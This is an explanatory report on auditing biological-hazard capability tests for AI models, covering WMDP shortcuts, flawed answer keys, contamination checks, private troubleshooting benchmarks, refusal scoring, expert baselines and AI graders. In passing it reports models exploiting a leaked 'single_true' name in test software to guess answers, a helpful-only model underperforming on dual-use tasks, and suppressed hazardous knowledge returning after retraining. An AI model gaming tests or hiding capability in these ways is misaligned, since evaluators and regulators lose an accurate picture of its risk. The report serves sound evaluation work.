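The WMDP audit gives more extreme cases. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, which the formula converts to knowing 28% of the answers, although this method requires no knowledge of biology. The formula would also imply that Llama 3.3 knows 40% of the answers to questions it never saw. Removing the shortcut questions before applying the formula fixes the error in the invented example, where 47.5% on the remaining questions corrects to 30%. Real models can also use partial knowledge to rule out one or two options and guess among the rest, and the formula doesn't account for that either.

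### Wrong and disputed keys

A model that knows the right answer loses the mark if the answer key is wrong. If, for illustration, 5% of the keys were wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 95%, and an inspector might attribute the missing 5 points to ignorance. On a test of hazardous capability, this is the more dangerous kind of error because it makes the model look safer than it is.

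A non-expert can find suspect answers in the key by running several strong models and listing the questions where most of them choose the same option and the key has a different one. But the models may share a misconception, so the list can't show whether the models or the key are correct. O'Brien and colleagues reprint a WMDP question whose last option is "Both A and C" and whose answer in the key is A alone. Option C also reads like a reasonable answer, and only someone who knows the subject can judge whether the question writer had a good reason to reject it.

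Experts may not quickly settle whether a suspicious question is flawed. Jin and colleagues cite figures from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, on which the experts who checked it scored only about 65% to 67%. The answers marked wrong may reflect errors in the key, experts' mistakes, or questions that were too hard for them. A sensible procedure is to have a new expert answer each suspicious question before seeing the key, then debate any difference with the question writer.

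Unclear wording can also make a test understate a model's knowledge. Balepur and colleagues used language models to check questions from 12 benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use for writing multiple-choice questions. Averaged across the benchmarks, accuracy was 75% on questions that broke two or more rules and 84% on the others.

A language model isn't a safe substitute for an expert when repairing the questions. Balepur and colleagues had three models rewrite flawed TruthfulQA questions, and 56% to 68% of the rewrites contained a new error. They found a similar problem in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with extra options that language models wrote and that were meant to be wrong. They estimate that the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes, the answer in the key is "zero", but one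 of the added options is "does not change". MMLU-Pro is harder partly because models have to guess which of two correct options is marked correct.

### Signs that a model has seen the test

WMDP has been public since March 2024, so its questions may be in the training data of any model trained since then. O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 in their audit partly because its reported training data end in December 2023. It scored highest of the three models when given only the answer options, so contamination is an unlikely explanation for the shortcuts. Inspectors in late 2026 can't rely on an early training cutoff to rule out contamination, since current models generally have much more recent training data.

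Testers can search the web for the questions. Balepur and colleagues automated this by having a model judge whether search results contained a given question and its answer. Compared with people who searched by hand, the best version was right 71% of the time. It was usually right when it reported a match, but it missed many. (For a private test, typing the questions into a search engine would also give them to the search company.)

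Finding a question online doesn't show that a model benefited from it. On MMLU, Balepur and colleagues measured 85% accuracy on questions they found online and 75% on the others. But accuracy was higher on the online questions in only four of the 12 benchmarks, and the average difference was about 2 points, which is small enough to be noise. The questions that end up online may also be easier or harder than the rest to begin with, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of memorisation.

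Changing a question while keeping the correct answer the same is more informative. The tester can reorder the options without knowing the subject, and a model that memorised the letter will start to fail. The tester only has to set aside options such as "Both A and C", which become false when the order changes. A model that memorised the words of the answer will still get it right, so the tester also needs to reword the question or write a new one about the same fact. A non-expert can run the comparison, but an expert has to confirm that the new version has the same answer and is about as difficult. Otherwise, a fall in accuracy may only mean that the new question is worse.

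The 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues withheld could also help detect contamination. Zephyr-7B did about equally well on the withheld and public questions, so if a current model did much better on the public ones, contamination would be a likely reason. A model may well have memorised the answer key if it keeps choosing answers that the key marks as correct but experts know to be wrong. Keeping the whole test private prevents much of this contamination.

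### Scoring by difficulty

A percentage treats all questions alike, so a model can raise its score by answering more easy ones. Item response theory puts the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the models on the same scale. In a common form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker models, and $c$ is the chance of guessing right. Jin and colleagues used this formula with $c = 0.25$ on 3,773 science questions. They fixed $a$ at 1 for every question because twelve models were far too few to estimate it separately for each. With these settings, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. Two units higher on the scale, the chance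 is 91%, and two units lower it is 34%.

It would be natural to expect correct answers to hard questions to count for more. In this version they count for less, because they are more likely to be guesses. When a program estimates a model's ability, each question has the weight

$$w = \frac{P - c}{P(1-c)}$$

which is 0.96 if the model had a 90% chance of getting it right and 0.22 if it had a 30% chance. Two models with the same percentage can therefore receive different ability estimates. The method also shows when a model's pattern of answers is odd. A model that misses easy questions and gets many hard ones right may have memorised part of the test.

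Jin and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from the share $p$ of their models that got it right:

$$b = \ln\frac{1-p}{p - 0.25}$$

This has no solution when $p$ is 25% or lower, so they gave such questions the highest difficulty their scale allowed. A wrong answer key would produce the same result, so an expert should check these questions before anyone treats them as hard. Conversely, a question looks easy if every model can guess the answer from the options, and the formula doesn't show that the models didn't need the knowledge. Scoring by difficulty therefore can't replace the options-only check.

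The method is most useful for deciding how much to trust a score. Under Jin and colleagues' settings, a question four units below a model's ability, which is far too easy for it, provides about one-eleventh as much information as one that matches its ability. A test of such questions would give an ability estimate more than three times as uncertain as the estimate from a well-matched test of the same length.

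Scoring by difficulty also helps when builders replace old questions. They can keep some of the old questions as anchors to link the new scale to the old one, so that scores from different years remain comparable. Jin and colleagues proposed this for their own test but have tried it only on simulated data.

### Saturation and current scores

Few WMDP scores are public as of late 2026. The *WMDP* page on LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists only one model, xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking, at 84.0%. Developers still run the test, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes it alongside the Virology Capabilities Test. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) had already described an earlier model's biology capabilities as well above human expert baselines.

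The 84.0% isn't broken down by field, so it can't show how close the biology part is to saturation. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had already scored 72% on biology. If the two scores cover similar enough material to compare, they show only a modest gain over a period in which models improved enormously. Some of the remaining 16 points may also be out of reach because some answer keys are wrong. An inspector could learn little from a further rise of a few points about whether a new model is more dangerous.

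A saturated test is still useful for detecting that a developer has removed knowledge from a model. Suppose that capable models score 84% and a model without the knowledge scores 35%. 100 randomly chosen questions would be enough to establish such a large difference. O'Brien and colleagues found that when their filtered models couldn't see the answer options, they did no better than guessing, or barely better. The ordinary model scored only 36%, but the comparison still showed that filtering had worked.

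A low score doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. Even a model that isn't withholding answers may hold the knowledge in a form it can't use. O'Brien and colleagues tested this possibility with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking lowered the scores, but further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid much of the effect. The same training didn't restore the filtered models' scores. An inspector with access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) could retrain a copy on harmless text and repeat the test without knowing any biology. If the score recovers, the model already had the knowledge before retraining.

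## Commissioning private troubleshooting tests from experts

Public tests of biology facts no longer separate the strongest models well, and a weapons maker would need much more than facts. Developers therefore also use private tests about laboratory work that has gone wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used to judge whether its latest model could give a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon. All four concern practical laboratory skills. (A system card is the report on testing and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model.)

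### Why ask about failed experiments

OpenAI hypothesizes that laboratory work is one of a novice's main obstacles, especially the tacit knowledge that people pick up by doing a job and seldom write down. A published method gives temperatures and times, for example, but rarely describes what a sample looks like when a step has gone slightly wrong. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge. To answer some of them, a person would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. The rest are meant to be answerable only by someone who has tried the procedure.

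Experts' troubleshooting knowledge is hard to look up, so the answers are less likely to be in a model's training data. A correct answer is also better evidence of uplift, because a search engine probably wouldn't have supplied it.

Troubleshooting suits indirect testing because harmless and dangerous work share many techniques. A model that can work out why a harmless culture died can probably do the same for a dangerous one. SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that a panel of experts considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers techniques with possible harmful uses but leaves out overtly hazardous material.

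SecureBio's results give that assumption some support. Its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work on viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7% on that test and 56.2% on the general molecular biology test. The questions differ, so the model may not be better at the dangerous work, but nothing suggests that its skill disappeared on dangerous subjects.

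The drawback is that a troubleshooting key may be the first written record of some of an expert's tacit knowledge. Much of the knowledge behind WMDP is already in print. A troubleshooting key therefore needs better protection than a key to textbook questions, even if every procedure in it is harmless.

### From recruiting specialists to fixing a threshold

To build TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI recruited scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering and asked them to write out procedures they had personally used, including every step, piece of equipment and ingredient. Anyone who had adapted a procedure from a publication had to change at least several steps significantly. The scientists then wrote three questions about each procedure. For each question, they introduced a realistic mistake and described the failed result. This produced 156 questions from 52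 procedures.

Writing several questions per procedure saves experts' time, but it makes the score less certain. With 156 independent questions, a score of 48% would have a margin of error of about 8 points. If a model got all three questions right for each procedure it understood and all three wrong for the rest, the test would in effect have only 52 questions, and the margin would be about 14 points. The true margin lies between these.

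Other specialists should then answer each question without seeing the writer's answer. People who read the answer first tend to find it convincing and may not notice that another answer fits the question equally well. OpenAI reports an "independent expert review" of TroubleshootingBench but doesn't say whether the reviewers answered the questions before seeing the answer key.

Whoever commissions the test also has to discard disputed questions, but can't discard every question that a specialist gets wrong. Virologists averaged about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test. If two of them independently answered all 322 questions at that rate, both would match the key on only about 16. Deleting the rest would leave a very short test of the easiest material. A specialist who disagrees with the key should instead debate the answer with the question's writer, as with a suspect key in a public test.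 If the specialist comes to accept the writer's reasoning, the question was just hard and should stay, but otherwise it should be discarded.

Experts who didn't write or review the questions then answer them to provide a human baseline. Finally, the people who will act on the result must decide what score would trigger action before anyone tests the model, because it's easy to think of reasons for a higher threshold after seeing the score.

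### A brewing case, from draft to marking criteria

An invented example shows what the reviewers contribute. Homebrewers add a little sugar just before bottling, and the yeast turns it into the gas that makes the beer fizzy. An experienced brewer drafts the question "Two weeks after bottling, some bottles gush when opened and others are flat. What went wrong?" The brewer's own answer is that the sugar wasn't evenly mixed.

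Three other brewers answer the question blind. One agrees with the writer. Another suspects that microbes in dirty bottles produced extra gas. The third thinks some bottles stood in a colder place and need more time. Nothing in the question favors any one of these answers, and a web search would turn up all three.

The writer's notes on the batch would settle it, but nobody has published them. The revised question reads: "A brewer pours sugar syrup gently into a full bucket of beer, taking care not to let in air, and fills 40 numbered bottles from a tap at the bottom. After six weeks in the same cupboard, the first ten bottles gush and the last ten are flat. What happened, and what should the brewer do now and next time?"

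Two more brewers try this version. One gives the writer's answer, that the syrup is denser than beer and sank to the bottom, so the first bottles got most of the sugar. The other blames a dirty tap, which would contaminate the first bottles most but wouldn't make the last ones flat. The brewer concedes this when the writer points it out, and the writer keeps the question.

The writer can now draw up the marking criteria. SecureBio marks World Class Bio, a 96-question test of rare expert knowledge, against points that an answer must include and errors that it must not contain. The brewing question could use the same form:

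| Type | Criterion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Required | The syrup sank, so the first bottles got more sugar | Explains both the gushing and the flat bottles |
| Required | Chill the first bottles and release the pressure carefully | They could burst |
| Required | Next time, run the beer onto the syrup or stir gently | Mixes in the sugar without much air |
| Disqualifying | Add more sugar to every bottle now | Raises the pressure in bottles that may already burst |
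| Disqualifying | Use less sugar for the whole batch next time | Leaves the mixing problem and makes the flat bottles flatter |

The disqualifying errors matter because a fluent answer can contain both the right diagnosis and dangerous advice. They take experience to write because the brewer has to predict which bad advice will sound sensible.

This question required a writer, five blind answers and a discussion. At that rate, a test as long as TroubleshootingBench would require 780 blind answers before anyone measured a baseline, so test builders have a strong incentive to use fewer reviewers.

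### The tests in use

The most recent published scores for these tests come from two system cards of September 2026, OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Claude Mythos 5.1. In the table, the figures in brackets are OpenAI's scores when it counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Items | Writers and key | Human baseline | Threshold | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short-answer questions | PhD scientists; OpenAI holds the key | 12 experts, 36.4% at the 80th percentile | 36.4% | Astra 48.4% (63.5%) |
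| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short-answer questions | The research organisation FutureHouse; OpenAI adapted them and holds its version of the key | 19 experts, 54% at the 80th percentile | 54% | Astra 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 four-option questions | Gryphon Scientific and OpenAI, which hold the key | 80% for the experts' most common answers | 80% | Astra 63.3% (90.0%) |
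| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions with four to ten statements each | Virologists; SecureBio holds the key and lets developers run the test | 36 experts, 22.1% on average | OpenAI 31%, Anthropic 22.1% | Astra 55.8% (63.1%), Mythos 5.1 58% |
| Long-form virology | 2 tasks | Anthropic, with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | None in the card | 0.80 | Mythos 5.1 0.81 and 0.87 |

The long-form virology tasks differ most from the others. The model has to design a complex process for acquiring a pathogen from beginning to end, rather than answer separate questions. This is closer to the real hazard than diagnosing a single mistake, and it tests whether a model can combine its knowledge into a plan. But with only two tasks, the result depends heavily on which two the writers chose, and one of the scores is only 0.01 above the threshold. Anthropic was already using long-form virology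 tasks in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5.

The format of the Virology Capabilities Test explains much of the experts' low average. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and the model or person has to select every true statement and no false ones. If someone judges each of $k$ statements correctly with probability $q$, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting the question right is

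$$P = q^k$$

On a question with six statements, someone who judges about 78% of statements correctly would get full credit only about 22% of the time, while someone who judges about 91% correctly would get it about 57% of the time. The experts could therefore know a lot of virology and still score 22%. A model that scores more than twice as high may be making fewer than half as many mistakes per statement rather than having twice the knowledge.

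The strict marking also makes it hard to score well by guessing. Choosing true or false at random would succeed on about 6% of questions with four statements and 0.1% of those with ten. The latest OpenAI and Anthropic models score 55% to 59% before any adjustment, which can't come from blind guessing, although a model could still pick up cues from the wording.

Of OpenAI's two short-answer tests, ProtocolQA puts glaring errors into well-known published procedures, while TroubleshootingBench puts subtle ones into procedures that aren't online. As expected, the experts' 80th-percentile score was lower on TroubleshootingBench (36.4%) than on ProtocolQA (54%). Astra unexpectedly scored higher on TroubleshootingBench (48.4%) than on ProtocolQA (41.4%). The 7-point gap could be chance, but there is no sign of the drop one would expect if the model depended on published text.

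Astra may have learned, or be able to work out, practical knowledge that nobody put online. Alternatively, careful general reasoning may be enough for many TroubleshootingBench questions. Different experts also took the two tests, and one test may be marked more strictly than the other. Someone who could read the questions might be able to choose between these explanations.

### Three ways to count a refusal

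Refusals make these scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model answers $c$ of $n$ questions correctly and refuses $r$. The raw score is $c/n$, which counts refusals as wrong answers. OpenAI also reports $(c+r)/n$, which counts them as correct. SecureBio uses $c/(n-r)$, which excludes the refused questions.

The choice of how to score refusals decides whether Astra passed the tacit-knowledge test. Its published percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60. The raw score is 63%, below the 80% threshold. OpenAI's adjusted score is 90%, and SecureBio's method would give about 86%. OpenAI uses its adjusted score because it wants a conservative upper bound. Astra passed three of the four tests on that basis and two on raw scores.

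Leaving out refusals works badly when a model refuses most of a test. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and got a higher share of the rest right than GPT-5.5 did. The questions it answered may have been easier, so this result doesn't show that Opus 4 knew more about dangerous viruses.

Testing a "helpful-only" version, which has had no refusal training, avoids most of this arithmetic. Anthropic took several of its scores on these biology tests from an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of the dual-use or harmful tasks. It may also be more or less capable than the finished model, so an inspector should ask which version produced each score.

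### What an expert baseline establishes

A model's score of 48% might look like a failure to an official unless a baseline shows that most of the PhD scientists who tried the questions did worse. But the baselines for these tests are less reliable than their reported precision suggests.

Twelve experts are too few to locate an 80th percentile precisely. Even if OpenAI had chosen them at random from all suitable scientists, there would be about a 7% chance ($0.8^{12}$) that all of them scored below the true 80th percentile. The range from the sixth-best score, which is near the middle of the group, to the best score would contain the true 80th percentile about 91% of the time. The 36.4% threshold could therefore be well off in either direction.

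Luck also affects scores more when each expert answers fewer questions. SecureBio notes that experts often receive only some of the questions in a test. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.5 outscored all but one expert, who had answered only two questions. Suppose every virologist had a 22.1% chance of answering each question correctly, and each answered 30 questions. Luck alone would then put the 80th percentile at about 28%. OpenAI's threshold for the virology test is 31%, so some of the apparent gap between average and excellent virologists may be luck.

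An expert in one subject may also be close to a novice in another. TroubleshootingBench covers virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering, and few people have hands-on experience in all four. A virologist's result on a protein engineering problem would be a poor measure of what a protein engineer could do. OpenAI's card doesn't state whether the 12 experts were matched to questions in their own fields.

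The baseline for the tacit-knowledge test has the opposite bias. OpenAI based it on the experts' most common answer to each question, and a group's vote is usually more accurate than its members' individual answers. If five people independently answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 65% of the time, the majority is right about 76% of the time. The two results therefore shouldn't carry the same weight, since a model has to beat a panel to pass this test and a strong individual to pass TroubleshootingBench.

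Time limits complicate the comparison further. Anthropic ran a separate test with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics that involves analysing RNA sequences and designing better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people working in machine learning and biology and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The models got two hours of computing time with their tools, but a model can write and run far more code in that time than a person can. Anthropic also ran a version in which models had 24 hours and could study eight earlier attempts, and it warned that those results aren't comparable with the human scores.

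A model that outscores specialists working under a time limit may not outscore them when they have a week, a library and a colleague to ask. The second situation is closer to that of someone planning a weapon, who can take as long as the work requires. OpenAI's card doesn't state how long the experts had on TroubleshootingBench or whether they could search the internet. If they worked quickly and from memory, the 36.4% baseline understates what they could do.

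Setting the threshold too low errs on the side of safety, because models reach it sooner and so trigger precautions sooner. The drawback is that every new model soon passes it.

OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, but none of these baselines involves them. The comparison is with experts because a model that troubleshoots better than most of them might replace the experienced colleague a novice lacks. Only experiments with novices can show whether they can follow such a model's advice at the bench, and OpenAI says that laboratory studies of uplift may still change its conclusion.

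### Choosing a threshold and keeping to it

OpenAI and Anthropic use the same virologists' results but set different thresholds. Anthropic treats the experts' average of 22.1% as a sign of notable capability. OpenAI uses 31%, rounded from 30.8%, the score of an expert at the 78th percentile. The difference no longer matters for their own models, which score far above both thresholds. But Meta's model scored 23.8% on the text-only part of the test. On the full test, the same score would have been above Anthropic's threshold and below OpenAI's.

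A developer that runs several tests also needs a rule for combining the results. Astra fell short on ProtocolQA whichever way OpenAI counted refusals, but OpenAI still decided, as a precaution, to treat the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry. This was reasonable, because failing one test doesn't cancel success on three others. However, a developer that wanted the opposite result could cite the same failure, and an inspector can be sure the developer didn't choose its rule to fit the result only if the rule was stated beforehand.

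Anthropic's conclusion is similarly cautious. Its lower threshold, CB-1, applies to a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, and it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it does. MCNAIR points out in a review that, because Anthropic already assumes this, its assessment now focuses on whether models can replace or speed up expert researchers. A slightly higher troubleshooting score would therefore not change how Anthropic handles its next model.

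It is less clear what result would change a developer's mind at the higher level. Anthropic's second threshold, CB-2, applies to a model that could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop novel weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its November 2026 model hadn't reached CB-2, but complained that nobody knew what kind of higher number would have met the threshold. In an earlier review, *Claude Opus 4.8*, he argued that Anthropic had made CB-2 strictly harder to reach. He noted that Anthropic called the change a clarification in its system card but a revision in its policy.

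OpenAI publishes numbers for its higher threshold. It based them on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting them was difficult. For three new tests, though, it published the numbers in the same document as the first results. OpenAI may well have chosen them before it ran the tests, but outsiders can't confirm that. Publishing the numbers in advance would let them do so without revealing any test questions.

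### What outsiders lose when they can't read the test

O'Brien and colleagues could check WMDP for shortcuts because they had all the questions and the answer key. Only OpenAI and the people it chooses can run a similar check on TroubleshootingBench.

An outsider also can't tell how high a perfect model would score. OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation, although Astra scored only 48%, or 63% with all refusals counted as correct. It doesn't explain why scores would stop rising so far below 100%. Some of the remaining questions may have wrong keys or unclear wording, or the marking criteria may reject good alternative fixes. If so, 48% understates what the model can do. If the remaining questions are sound, the test can still measure substantial improvement, and OpenAI would be retiring it too early.

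Sometimes the developer finds a fault and discloses it. In another OpenAI test, a model had to work out which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. The model wasn't supposed to know that exactly one would. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some unfinished versions of its model had guessed this from a name in the test software that included "single_true". OpenAI is now retiring the test, partly for this reason. The scores alone, 7.6% for the previous model and zero for Astra, would not have revealed the problem.

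The software that runs a test can change the result. When Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which is plausible with 322 questions. An inspector therefore shouldn't read anything into a gap of 3 or 4 points between models, particularly when different organisations ran the tests.

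Having someone else repeat the test is a partial substitute for publishing it. SecureBio ran the virology test on a pre-release version of Astra and reported a score of 57.8% on the questions the model was willing to answer. OpenAI's published figures imply about 60% by the same method, a difference well within the margin of error. This is good evidence that OpenAI ran the test properly and reported it honestly, but not that the answer key is correct, because both used the key SecureBio supplied.

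## Grading open answers when the inspector does not know the subject

A program can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing letters. But when a model writes a diagnosis of a failed experiment, someone has to decide whether the diagnosis is right. An inspector who doesn't know the subject can't do that, so they have to rely on a grader and assess how good the grader is without being able to judge the answers themselves.

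### Four ways to mark an answer

The simplest method is exact match, in which a program checks whether the model's answer is identical to the key's. The inspector can rerun the program and get the same score. Exact match suits answers that are a single number or name, but even then it makes mistakes. If the key gives a beer's final density as 1.012, the program will reject "3.1 degrees Plato", the same density on another scale brewers use. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a more flexible method, which trains a small model on a larger model's verdicts to decide whether an answer matches the reference. Eleven people checked a sample of the larger model's verdicts and agreed with 97.5% of them.

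An outside expert can instead mark each answer against a rubric that lists, for the badly mixed beer, the required points and disqualifying errors. The expert can also recognise a good answer that the rubric doesn't list. The inspector sees only the marks, but can ask several experts to mark the same answers separately, without telling them which model wrote each one. If the experts agree, the marks don't depend much on who gave them, though the experts may all be wrong in the same way.

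An AI grader can apply the same rubric to thousands of answers at little cost and explain each mark, but the explanations are less useful to a non-expert than they look. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that AI graders' output often seems coherent and plausible even when it's wrong, and that a model's performance at a task may limit how well it can judge that task.

Finally, the key holder can mark the answers and report only whether the model passed or failed. This reveals the least about the hazard, but the inspector can't tell whether a failing model missed the threshold by one question or by fifty, and can't apply a different threshold later.

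The inspector can at least check that the verdicts aren't arbitrary, for example by mixing in answers from control models without telling the key holder which of them have the capability. A key holder who tossed a coin for each verdict would have a 1 in 256 chance of getting eight controls right. But controls that clearly have or clearly lack the capability don't show whether the marking is accurate near the threshold, where accuracy matters most.

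| Method | What the inspector sees | What the inspector takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The score and the program that produced it | The key, and that correct answers will use its wording |
| Expert with a rubric | Marks, and how closely several experts agree | The rubric and the experts' competence |
| AI grader with a rubric | Marks, the grader's identity, and the results of repeat runs | The rubric, and that the grader's marks mean what an expert's would |
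| Pass or fail from the key holder | One word | The key, the marking, the threshold and the key holder's honesty |

### An AI grader checked against three experts

In the FUSE study, Jin and colleagues scored knowledge, refusals and the usability of answers separately, and compared an AI grader with human experts. The grader, a small 2024 OpenAI model called GPT-4o-mini, gave each conversation a refusal score out of 100, where higher is safer, and each answer a usability score out of 100, where higher is more dangerous. Three specialists in chemical and biological safety then scored 50 conversations and 50 answers without seeing the model's name or the AI grader's scores.

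| Measure | Refusal | Usability |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the experts (intraclass correlation) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Rank correlation between the AI grader and the experts (Spearman) | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Experts' average score | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| AI grader's average score | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Difference | +23.8 | +18.4 |

An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in marks that is due to differences between the answers rather than between the markers. The values of 0.91 and 0.85 mean the experts were close to interchangeable. A Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores, so it would be 1 if the AI grader ranked every item as the experts did, even if its scores were different. The AI grader kept much of the experts' order, but with 50 answers, the correlation for usability could plausibly be as low as 0.38 or as high as 0.79.

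Compared with the experts' judgments, the grader's high refusal scores made the models look safer, while its high usability scores made their answers look more dangerous.

### Why this grader can rank but can't apply a threshold

Let $E$ be the experts' score for an answer and $J$ the AI grader's. Suppose that

$$J = g(E) + \varepsilon$$

where $g$ converts the experts' scale to the grader's and $\varepsilon$ is random error. To rank models, $g$ only has to rise whenever $E$ rises, because the random errors mostly cancel out when the grader averages hundreds of answers from each model. A threshold of $T$ on the experts' scale becomes $g(T)$ on the grader's, so anyone who wants to apply it has to know what $g$ is.

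Subtracting the AI grader's average error of 23.8 points would not correct its refusal scores, because the error varied with the type of conversation. The scores were typically 3.5 points too high on conversations that most of the experts called safe, 33.2 points too high on borderline ones and 46.0 points too high on unsafe ones. After the subtraction, a typical safe conversation would still score about 20 points too low and a typical unsafe one about 22 points too high. For usability, the pattern was reversed, with the largest error on safe answers (31.7) and the smallest on unsafe ones (2.3).

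The usability scores show how this could affect a regulation. GPT-4o-mini gave the twelve models average scores from 69.3 to 78.0. Jin and colleagues used the experts' marks to convert these to the experts' scale, which lowered the range to 51.5 to 56.1 and kept the models in much the same order. All twelve models would have exceeded a hypothetical regulatory limit of 60 before the conversion, and none would have exceeded it afterwards. Even the converted scores are a weak basis for a legal limit, because the conversion depends on only 50 answers.

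Using experts doesn't entirely solve this problem. On the refusal scale, the three experts gave average scores of 62.9, 62.1 and 51.2. If a model needed 60 to pass, two of them would have passed this set of conversations and one would have failed it, despite the intraclass correlation of 0.91. A rule that sets a threshold therefore also has to specify who grades the answers.

It may be easier to have the same grader mark the human baseline. If it overscores people and models by the same amount, the comparison between them still holds. But graders may favor some writers over others. GPT-4o-mini's usability scores for OpenAI's models were 7.9 points above the average from five other AI graders, while for other companies' models the gap was 1.4 to 2.6 points. That is a bias of at least 5 points, when only 8.6 points separated the highest of the twelve models from the lowest. The usability ranking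 is therefore not very reliable for comparing models from different companies, although the refusal ranking barely changed when the other AI graders did the scoring.

The three experts also disagreed most about the rubric component closest to uplift, which scores how far an answer goes beyond what is publicly documented. Their averages on this component, one of four, were 4.4, 4.1 and 9.8 out of 25. An inspector who wants to know how much a model adds to a search engine would have less expert agreement to rely on than one who uses the total score.

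FUSE's knowledge test needed no AI grader because its 3,773 questions were multiple-choice, but its scores were also better for ranking models than for measuring how much they knew. Only 304 questions dealt with a specific hazard. The models ranked in nearly the same order on these as on the whole test (a rank correlation of 0.93), but their accuracy was 3.8 points lower on average. On the 138 questions closest to practical misuse, one model scored 16.8 points below its overall result. A high score on the whole test can therefore overstate what a model knows about the hazards.

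### What the answer key does for a weak grader

In FUSE, GPT-4o-mini had a rubric but no answer key, because it was scoring how dangerous each answer was. Troubleshooting tests usually have a key, which makes a large difference to weak graders.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six low-cost AI graders mark answers to 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the graders explained 0.2%. More expensive graders gave nearly the same marks. Lin then removed parts of the marking scheme for twelve of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria left the intraclass correlation at about 0.88. Removing the official answer as well lowered it to 0.63 and raised scores by about 7 points out of 100.

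The graders could still tell good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question they could solve themselves. When they could check answers only against the key, the gap between better and worse answers shrank to about a third of its size. An inspector who lacks the hazardous knowledge would have only the key for almost every question. No person marked any of Lin's answers, so the study shows that the cheap graders were consistent, but not that they agreed with human examiners. The graders were also fairly capable 2026 models, and a much weaker one might not do as well.

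*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that Qwen3-4B, a very small model, agreed with human markers on difficult science questions almost as well as the markers agreed with one another. An earlier study, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), found that models given a reference answer could accurately judge answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. Reference answers may also help weaker graders more. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), they raised the average agreement between AI graders from 76.6% to 81.4%, with larger relative gains for models that had struggled without them.

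These results are encouraging, but the human markers in the Qwen3-4B study also compared answers with the key, because the questions were too specialised for them to grade any other way. Their agreement with the small model shows that it can match answers to a key. Neither the people nor the model would reliably have noticed a correct answer that the key left out.

A reference answer can even make marking worse when a task has several good answers. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested a small grader on JudgeBench, a test of AI graders. With a reference answer, it reached 88.0% accuracy, only 6.7 points behind one of Anthropic's Opus models. But on tasks about following precise instructions, its accuracy was 28% with a reference answer and 50% with a checklist. Lin's finding that the criteria hardly mattered therefore probably depends on exam questions having an official answer. For an open-ended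 troubleshooting task, the rubric may matter more than the reference answer.

Running a grader twice is a poor way to tell whether it is bad, because a grader can give almost the same verdicts each time even without the information it needs. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 marked answers about a type of solar cell and then marked 300 of them again. It gave the same verdict 99.7% of the time with the answer key and 97.3% of the time with only the question and the answer being marked.

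Without a key, graders also tend to be generous. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with human markers in grading a chatbot that answers students' policy questions. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 1.44 for correctness and the human markers gave 1.24, with little agreement on individual answers. The averages were much closer (1.67 and 1.63) on whether the chatbot had kept to the text it was given, which the grader could check by comparing two passages. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which an AI grader with the reference solution found a critical flaw in a proof and gave it 1 point, but without the reference judged it essentially correct and gave it 7.

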